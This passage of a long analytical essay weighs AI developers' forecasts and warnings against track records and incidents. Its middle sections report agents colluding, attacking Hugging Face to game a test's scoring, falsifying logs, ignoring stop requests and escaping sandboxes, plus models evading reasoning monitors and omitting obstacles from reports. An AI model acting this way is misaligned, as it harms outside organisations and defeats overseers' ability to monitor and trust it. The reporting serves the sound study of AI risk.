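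Success on tasks of several days is presumably rarer still. The claim could still be true, since interns have supervisors, and one who finished a third of his day-long assignments alone might be worth having. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that agents seldom did high-level planning, but interns seldom do it either. It is therefore fair to count the forecast as met if "intern" means a helper who needs a lot of supervision. That is weak evidence that OpenAI will meet its next target, an automated researcher by March 2028, because researchers have to choose what to study, and agents rarely do that.

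### Forecasts about the world

Musk was wrong about what AI would be able to do. Hinton expected AI to overtake radiologists at reading scans, and concluded that hospitals would no longer need to train them. His error was only partly about capability, because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job and hospitals change slowly. He allowed that it might take ten years, but his conclusion was wrong even then.

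Altman has admitted to a similar mistake. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*, he said in August 2026 that he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4, especially to software businesses. He blamed the economy's inertia and said people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also said in 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected.

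In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the writer Richard Hanania thinks people should separate the forecast that AI would improve very quickly from the forecast that it would transform the world. He accepts that the first has clearly been right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. The limited evidence in the table supports him, since developers' dates for what models can do have slipped by months, while their expectations of how society would use them have been wrong by years.

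### "AI 2027"

The most detailed forecast to reach its first deadlines came from outside the companies, although its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The two are consistent if a forecaster thinks AGI could arrive much later than expected but not much sooner.

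In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its *AI 2027* scenario. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%, so a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

The individual predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which had about $20 billion. It gave OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while the real leader was at most about two months ahead. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned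 computing power, and counting all 15 equally would have raised the pace to 75% of the forecast. To their credit, the authors chose the lower figure.

Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that even 65% was too generous, because AI's contribution to the speed of AI research, on which the whole scenario depends, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Benchmark scores and datacenter construction accounted for much of the rest of the 65% figure. A reply pointed out that revenue had since passed the prediction, which is better evidence that the models are useful.

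In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly. The project also recorded some clear misses. China had not merged its AI companies into a national project, although in the story it had done so by then. Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the story. The largest error concerned how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Most of these misses concern what governments and the public would do, the same sort of thing that Altman got wrong.

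### What changed in November

Until late 2026, "AI 2027" seemed to have predicted the right direction but too fast a pace. Then, in a report on Anthropic published on 5 November, METR estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario.

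Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%. Such a low probability meant that either the model or the report of the acceleration was badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues concluded that it was the model. They all now expect that by the end of 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, a company will be able to get better results by replacing its human researchers with AI.

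The report is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters are revising their predictions in the wrong direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the "AI 2027" curve with OpenAI's figures for real research tasks and finds that the tasks agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the story predicts. He notes that Anthropic has not released comparable data. The two sides therefore rely on evidence from different companies. They also measure different things, since a company could make faster progress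 while its agents still failed at most long tasks.

Kokotajlo's group lengthened its timelines during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 he had moved his median date for automating a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November he shortened his forecasts again. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half, and worries that others are now overreacting. These large, quick changes are a reason to treat any one of these dates as provisional, including the latest.

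### Outside forecasters

Forecasters with no company to promote mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. In its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, as it had found with three earlier tests.

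Todd gives other examples. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and it was already $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have not finished checking the proof.

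Not everyone was too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey from the start of 2025 and found that respondents came close on most questions. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting a top score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best model scored 81%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

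The same institute's panel still thinks AGI is a long way off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The panel's underestimates of benchmark progress are consistent with its expectation of AGI in 2050, because its definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A model can win programming contests long before it can do that. Still, the panel's forecast for 2030 came true almost at once, so some of its later dates are probably too late as well. The wording of such questions also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*,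 its first report on the panel, after a critic pointed out that it had wrongly described a question about what panellists would later say as a question about AI progress itself.

Anyone can enter forecasts on the website Metaculus. By July 2026, its forecast date for "weakly general AI" had moved later, to August 2028, and its date for a stronger "first general AI system" was October 2032. The weaker standard requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, including an old video game that few developers now care about, so the forecast date can move later even while models improve. In an older analysis, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power.

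Developers and outsiders have tended to err in opposite directions, but the developers' forecasts of what models can do have mostly been closer to the truth.

### Why the record is hard to score

Vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said he had expected models to progress from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then towards professional work. This is a sensible way to describe progress, but nobody could say exactly when a model reached the level of a smart college student. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and others had foreseen models earning billions of dollars within five years. He may well have, but people tend to remember the predictions that came true, and a dated document would make this one stronger evidence.

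Selection also makes the record look worse than it is when a list includes only the most attention-grabbing predictions, because many of those will have failed. A complete list is fairer. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so about half came true in full. That score also depends on how hard the predictions were, since anyone can score well by predicting little change from year to year.

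Long forecasts also take years to settle. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his main claims. It rated three as on track and one, that freely downloadable models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade.

Marcus is much harsher in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, where he endorses the writer Casey Mock's claim that the predictions of people who warn of doom have been wrong "nearly without exception". That may be a reasonable complaint about how they expected governments to behave, which is Mock's main example, but it is hard to defend as a description of their forecasts about models. Marcus's own record is mixed too. Todd recalls that in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted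 AI's recent progress in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### From capability to danger

Developers have earned some trust for their forecasts of what their models will be able to do in the next year or two, though those abilities may arrive later than predicted. A new model comes out every few months, and its test results show whether the last forecast was too high or too low. Nobody gets such regular feedback on forecasts of catastrophe, so a developer's accuracy about coding ability does not show that their estimates of extinction risk are well calibrated.

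Some claims about danger are easier to check because they are closely tied to what models can do. In March 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic's models were approaching the point where they could help an unskilled person make a biological or chemical weapon, and that they might reach it that year. Anthropic tightened its safeguards to the matching level in 2025. But the company sets that level and decides when to apply it, and several more steps lie between a model that could help with an attack and an attack that kills many people. Those steps depend on criminals, suppliers, police and hospitals, and developers have not forecast other people's behaviour well.

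AI changed the economy slowly because customers had to change their habits. An agent that breaks into other people's computers does not depend on customers, so slow adoption does not mean that catastrophe must come later than developers expect. The record on adoption could make catastrophe seem either further away or closer than it is.

Claims about control are even harder to score. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that, unlike a benchmark forecast, the claim that a model is aligned can't be graded until something goes wrong. OpenAI could give dates for an automated intern and an automated researcher and measure its progress towards both. But Help Net Security reports that, in the same September announcement, the company said it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

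## Whether the dangerous capabilities they predicted have appeared

People can check whether models have gained the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, even though they can't test a forecast of catastrophe in advance. Developers have listed these abilities in safety frameworks, which are published policies that name dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the levels it describes.

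The ability to do harm, the tendency to act outside instructions and the harm actually done need separate evidence, because a model might be able to do great harm and never try to, while a weaker one might keep exceeding its instructions without doing much damage. By November 2026 there was good evidence that models had dangerous abilities in computer security, and clear examples of models acting outside their instructions, but the known damage was small.

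### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. The framework sets two thresholds for each area. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones.

For example, a model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and stronger ones for a Critical model, including during development, because a Critical model could do damage before release.

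The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains Anthropic's own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. CB-2 is more frightening because doctors may already have a treatment for a known disease but would not have one for a newly designed disease.

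The companies set these thresholds, choose the tests and judge the results themselves. They can also label a model as having reached a threshold before they are sure that it has.

### What the companies have declared

| Date | Model | Level declared | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
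| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI's finding |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, but not CB-2 | Anthropic's judgement, with some uncertainty about CB-2 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement, Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI's finding |

OpenAI said its declaration about biology was a precaution. When it gave GPT-5 the same label in August 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

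The evidence on cybersecurity built up quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach the level of cybersecurity capability it calls High. It gave that rating to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and later to all three GPT-5.6 models. According to OpenAI, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement.

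In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the threshold. This was a conclusion rather than a precaution, though it still relied on OpenAI's assessment of its own model. OpenAI kept the strongest capabilities from most customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

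People outside the companies have seen similar abilities in Anthropic's models. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has spent the year using them to find security flaws. One of its engineers said that Claude Mythos 5.2 found flaws at roughly twice the rate of its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source, but it gains little from reports of flaws that don't exist. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 flaws that other people had already published. This is weaker evidence, because the model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

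The newest declaration concerns self-improvement, the route to catastrophe that worries safety researchers most. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, states that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at High for self-improvement, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 eight days earlier. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the model did not trigger CB-2, and he strongly objects to how Anthropic applied its threshold for automated AI research. The two companies define their levels differently, so a declaration by one and not the other does not show how their models compare.

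### The biology trial

The best evidence that the early warnings about biology were premature is a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the groups appear to have differed by only one success. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI made the novices much less successful or more than twice as successful. Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested that models might double the chance of success in some areas, and the trial contradicts them less clearly than its headline figures imply.

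Still, about 19 in 20 novices failed even with AI. This is strong evidence that the models of 2025 could not turn an ordinary person into a competent laboratory worker. It was also a more demanding test than a virology questionnaire, because participants had to do the work by hand. The result is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people who already have the basic technical training that Anthropic's CB-1 assumes.

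### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest evidence about how models behave outside their instructions comes from July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) both appeared on 26 August and agree on most of what happened.

On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran on several models, but the one mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Some of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed among themselves.

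OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, with no way to communicate with the others. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on a message board, and within days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% quickly joined in.

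The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Most had already got their flags by a shortcut, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. METR thinks they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were searching for solutions. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how they had got the flags.

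METR found from the agents' written reasoning that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to help everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the outcome. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to do so, gave it permission.

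A few of the models refused to take part in the attack. One wrote that it was "clearly unethical" and left, and others took destructive action of their own to stop the transfer of private data. So what OpenAI had taught the models about acceptable conduct still had some effect, but it was too weak to stop most of them from joining once hundreds of others were taking part.

At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it. In every case METR saw, the aim the agent wrote down was to fool the scoring program, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because people investigating an incident rely on the same kind of record.

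The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also published some private test data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Meanwhile, the agents returned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July.

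OpenAI could have reacted much earlier. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, six weeks before the test. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service they were using. OpenAI's repair happened to erase the messages, and the company resumed testing because the people in charge of the repair did not know what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

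METR's researchers acknowledge limits to their account. Three of them spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. There was so much text that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and it admits that wanting companies to invite investigators again affected some of the wording. The main events are well established because the victim separately confirmed the break-in, but the exact percentages are less certain.

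### Breaches in other tests

Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests and got into the systems of real organisations. *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a TechRadar column by a manager at a security firm, notes that some of these incidents were quite unlike the attack on Hugging Face. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but configuration errors had left a route to the internet open.

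OpenAI, Meta and Google have disclosed hacking incidents too. Irregular Security, an Israeli company that tests models for developers, oversaw the tests in question for all four companies. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports him as saying that Irregular had set up the isolation incorrectly, that it fixed the problem the same day, and that the models had not defeated any safeguard. He has published few technical details, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

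If he is right, these breaches are weak evidence of misalignment, because a model that attacks a target after people have told it the target is pretend is more or less following instructions. They are better evidence of ability, since the models got past the organisations' real defences.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in late July. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during the institute's tests. The institute is a government body with no model to sell, so this is useful independent evidence, and it makes it harder to blame every such incident on commercial haste.

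Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested what agents would do with an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, supposedly from a test owned by Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that they posed as Epoch staff and tried more than 200 times to access its private records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the real one.

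Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. The instructions were extreme, and an employee told "never give up" all day might also do something foolish. But nobody had asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, and an employee would probably have reported that the problems did not exist.

These cases are among 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend, according to a count by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against AI agents. Half of the disclosures came more than about 70 days after the incident began. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% fully explained the cause and 12% named the exact model. Manifold benefits from alarm about agents, but its complaint about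 missing detail is fair, because without the cause a reader can't tell whether a model got past safeguards or had none in its way.

### Misalignment or careless testing

The case for blaming careless testing is strong. OpenAI ran the July test without many of the protections its customers get. It later measured how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software used with the model in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also did not run its system for monitoring written reasoning during the test. It says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

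Carelessness allowed the agents to reach another company, but it doesn't explain why they tried. The most important evidence on that comes from OpenAI's later review of the model's training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more and more often, and the training then reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. Safety researchers had predicted that training would reinforce unwanted behaviour in this way.

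The agents' behavior also resembles an older prediction that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather power. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own exercises and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

The resemblance is limited. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and nothing in either account suggests that they had any other reason to control Hugging Face. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

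LeCun's view that the agents did what people had asked fits the Irregular cases much better than the attack on Hugging Face, where many agents wrote that they were exceeding their task and went ahead anyway. That attack looks like a mild form of the misalignment developers predicted, which careless testing allowed to reach systems outside the test.

The carelessness is not very reassuring, because the people running these tests were among the best-informed in the world about what the models could do, and OpenAI had six weeks of warning.

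### Whether newer models behave better

The developers' own tests since the summer have been encouraging. OpenAI gave Astra difficult tasks and left forbidden systems within reach as bait, and Astra kept to its task. In comparable tests without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol had gone after the forbidden systems 56% of the time, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

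Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened environment, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of them. The figure fell to 21% for Mythos 5.1, released in September, and to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. If those numbers are a good guide to ordinary use, Anthropic reduced this behavior more than tenfold in about five months.

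It is uncertain how well tests predict a model's behaviour in real use. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also uses other evidence, such as transcripts of internal use and research into the models' inner workings.

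OpenAI has a similar difficulty. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra is also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. Mowshowitz expects monitoring of written reasoning to lose its value where it matters most, but he grants that for now it can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when the monitor also sees the model's actions.

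Overall, Anthropic judges the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its current models to be low, which counts against the view that such a catastrophe is imminent. But it had rated the risk "very low" until August, when it raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 despite the much better test results.

### From stolen passwords to catastrophe

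The known harm is mostly intrusions, stolen credentials, some exposed data and a lot of work for security teams. OpenAI says the July events did not affect its products or its customers' data. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and Amodei's belief that a more capable swarm could have caused one is an extrapolation.

The damage in July was low partly because of luck, so it is a poor measure of the danger. The agents were looking for information about a test, and Hugging Face happened to be where they expected to find it. If they had expected to find it on a hospital's network, they might have gone there, and the same clumsy behaviour could have done much more harm, though more of the agents might have refused.

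The argument from testimony is stronger mainly because people no longer have to rely on developers' word for everything. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI did, and a government institute saw models attack real targets in its own tests. Both support the claim that developers cannot yet reliably keep their most capable models within bounds. The claim about deadly abilities has strong support in computer security, but in biology it still rests largely on the companies' own judgement.

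Reasoning from these models to far more capable ones is much harder. The July agents left their plans in writing, where investigators could read them, but a superintelligence might not. People also made no organised effort to stop the agents until the very end, when Hugging Face shut them out and OpenAI ended the test. But the incidents are also consistent with a safer outcome, since the falling rates in Anthropic's tests could mean that developers will train this behaviour out of their models long before any of them could do lasting damage.

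METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that was outside the agreed scope. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running the models involved in similar situations and searching their training data for earlier cases. OpenAI has blocked access to the model that led the attack, and told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers could not use it.

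## Whether self-interest explains the warnings

Nobody outside the AI companies can check what their leaders believe about systems that do not exist yet, whereas investigators could read what the Hugging Face agents wrote. The companies also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on how the public sees their products. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after its staff warned that AI could kill everyone.

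### The charge

Critics argue that AI companies can benefit commercially from warning of extinction. The warnings advertise their products, since a machine that could overpower humanity must be very capable, and may frighten legislators into writing rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. According to Axios, critics accuse both Anthropic and OpenAI of trying to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would benefit them alone. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two colleagues, raised a different objection in March 2023: that the open letter calling for a pause drew attention to imaginary future risks and away from harms that AI companies were already causing.

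The timing has also made people suspicious. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and Amodei called for a slowdown four days later. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of Amodei's essay, though he thinks Amodei is mostly honest. Quartz had complained in January that the timing of "The Adolescence of Technology" was "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated Claude on the same day. That complaint is weak, since AI companies update their products so often that almost any date would coincide with an update.

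The coincidence in September is harder to dismiss, but Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei had timed his essay for the share sale. The essay would also have been an odd way to promote the sale. American securities law restricts how a company may advertise itself while it prepares an offering, which is why Anthropic put so little in its June notice. Its employees' posts about the end of the world during that period probably worried its lawyers.

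David Sacks, a technology investor whom Trump had appointed to lead White House policy on AI, made the best-known accusation a year earlier. Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Albergotti thought the accusation was convenient for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Sacks has also said that pessimism about AI is bad for the country, calling it a "self-inflicted injury" at the World Economic Forum in January, according to Fortune (2026).

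### What Clark said

Sacks was reacting to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech Clark (2025) had just published. In it, Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI, Clark said, find "true creatures" that are powerful and not fully predictable. Clark also complained that some people were spending huge sums to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

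Clark described himself as optimistic about how far the technology will go and about aligning it, though not certain of success. He was "deeply afraid" for two main reasons. The first was that AI systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter, and behave strangely when those goals do not quite match what people want. The second was that he could see the beginnings of a path to systems that design their successors.

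Some of Clark's speech supports Sacks. Clark said that public debate allows far more drastic policy changes than private debate among elites, and that a crisis gives politicians cover for ambitious measures. He clearly thought public worry could be politically useful, and he wanted to share his own worries with many more people.

But the measures he asked for do not look much like regulatory capture. He urged people to force companies such as his to share data on employment, to monitor how their products affect mental health and child safety, and to publish details about misaligned systems. Such rules might slightly favour large companies, which can easily afford to comply, but they would also give critics, journalists and regulators material to use against those companies. A company trying to keep out competitors would be more likely to ask for an expensive licence.

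### Admissions against interest

The opposite view is that a company deserves more belief than usual when it admits its product may be deadly. American courts apply a similar idea. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but if the speaker is unavailable, they allow a statement so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it.

Most industries accused of causing deaths have denied it. In 1954, American tobacco companies took out newspaper advertisements saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. Exxon's scientists were predicting global warming by the late 1970s, and the company later spent years stressing the uncertainty in public. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, compared the part of the AI industry that calls the risks fake to these companies in an October speech, quoted in RadarOnline's *Ex-Google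 Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026): "Big tobacco lied about lung cancer. Big oil lied about climate change." His comparison is not enough to show that companies which admit the risks are more credible, though that is a natural inference.

The ability that makes an AI model dangerous may be the same ability that customers want, whereas a cigarette's deadliness has never been a selling point. A bank that hears a model can break into almost any computer system may well want to use it to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do.

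How well the hype theory explains a warning depends on what the company admits. A company that warns that its model is extraordinarily powerful is also flattering itself, but one that admits it cannot tell whether its model is deceiving its developers gives customers a reason to distrust the product. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Pachocki's that monitoring written reasoning is becoming less reliable, are much closer to real admissions against interest, so the hype theory explains them poorly.

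Even these admissions do not seem to have hurt the companies much. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had first set, and that they opened about a third higher. Fast-growing revenue would explain this demand without any help from the warnings, but the demand does show that investors can hear that a product might end the world and still want to own part of the company. An admission that does a company no harm is weaker evidence that the speaker believes it than one that drives customers away, and the speakers may have guessed that these admissions would do no harm.

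### Before there was anything to sell

Developers' warnings began before they had a product to sell, which is evidence against the claim that they invented the danger as marketing. Altman published his 2015 post before OpenAI existed. In December 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell to the public, Clark and Amodei published a post on its blog about an AI system that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles instead of finishing the race.

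They had trained an agent to play a video game in which boats race around a course. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the way, and it learned to earn more by never finishing. It drove in circles through the same targets, crashing into walls and catching fire, for as long as the game lasted. Clark recalls Amodei saying he loved the boat because it "explains the safety problem". The post is hard to see as an advertisement, since it shows OpenAI's own system failing in a ridiculous way. It also describes an early case of the cheating that Christiano worries about today.

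Private emails are useful for a similar reason, because the writer is not addressing customers or voters. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of its founders' emails public in 2024. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether people could be stopped from developing AI. He had concluded that they almost certainly could not, and thought it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that one of the company's aims was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship".

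These emails make it very unlikely that the founders invented the fear for the public. They are imperfect evidence of what Altman thought, because Musk was a possible funder already famous for fearing AI, which gave Altman good reason to say he shared those concerns. The emails also show that wanting to beat a rival was part of the project from the beginning, though someone who fears a technology can still want to be the one who builds it.

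### Who warns and who reassures

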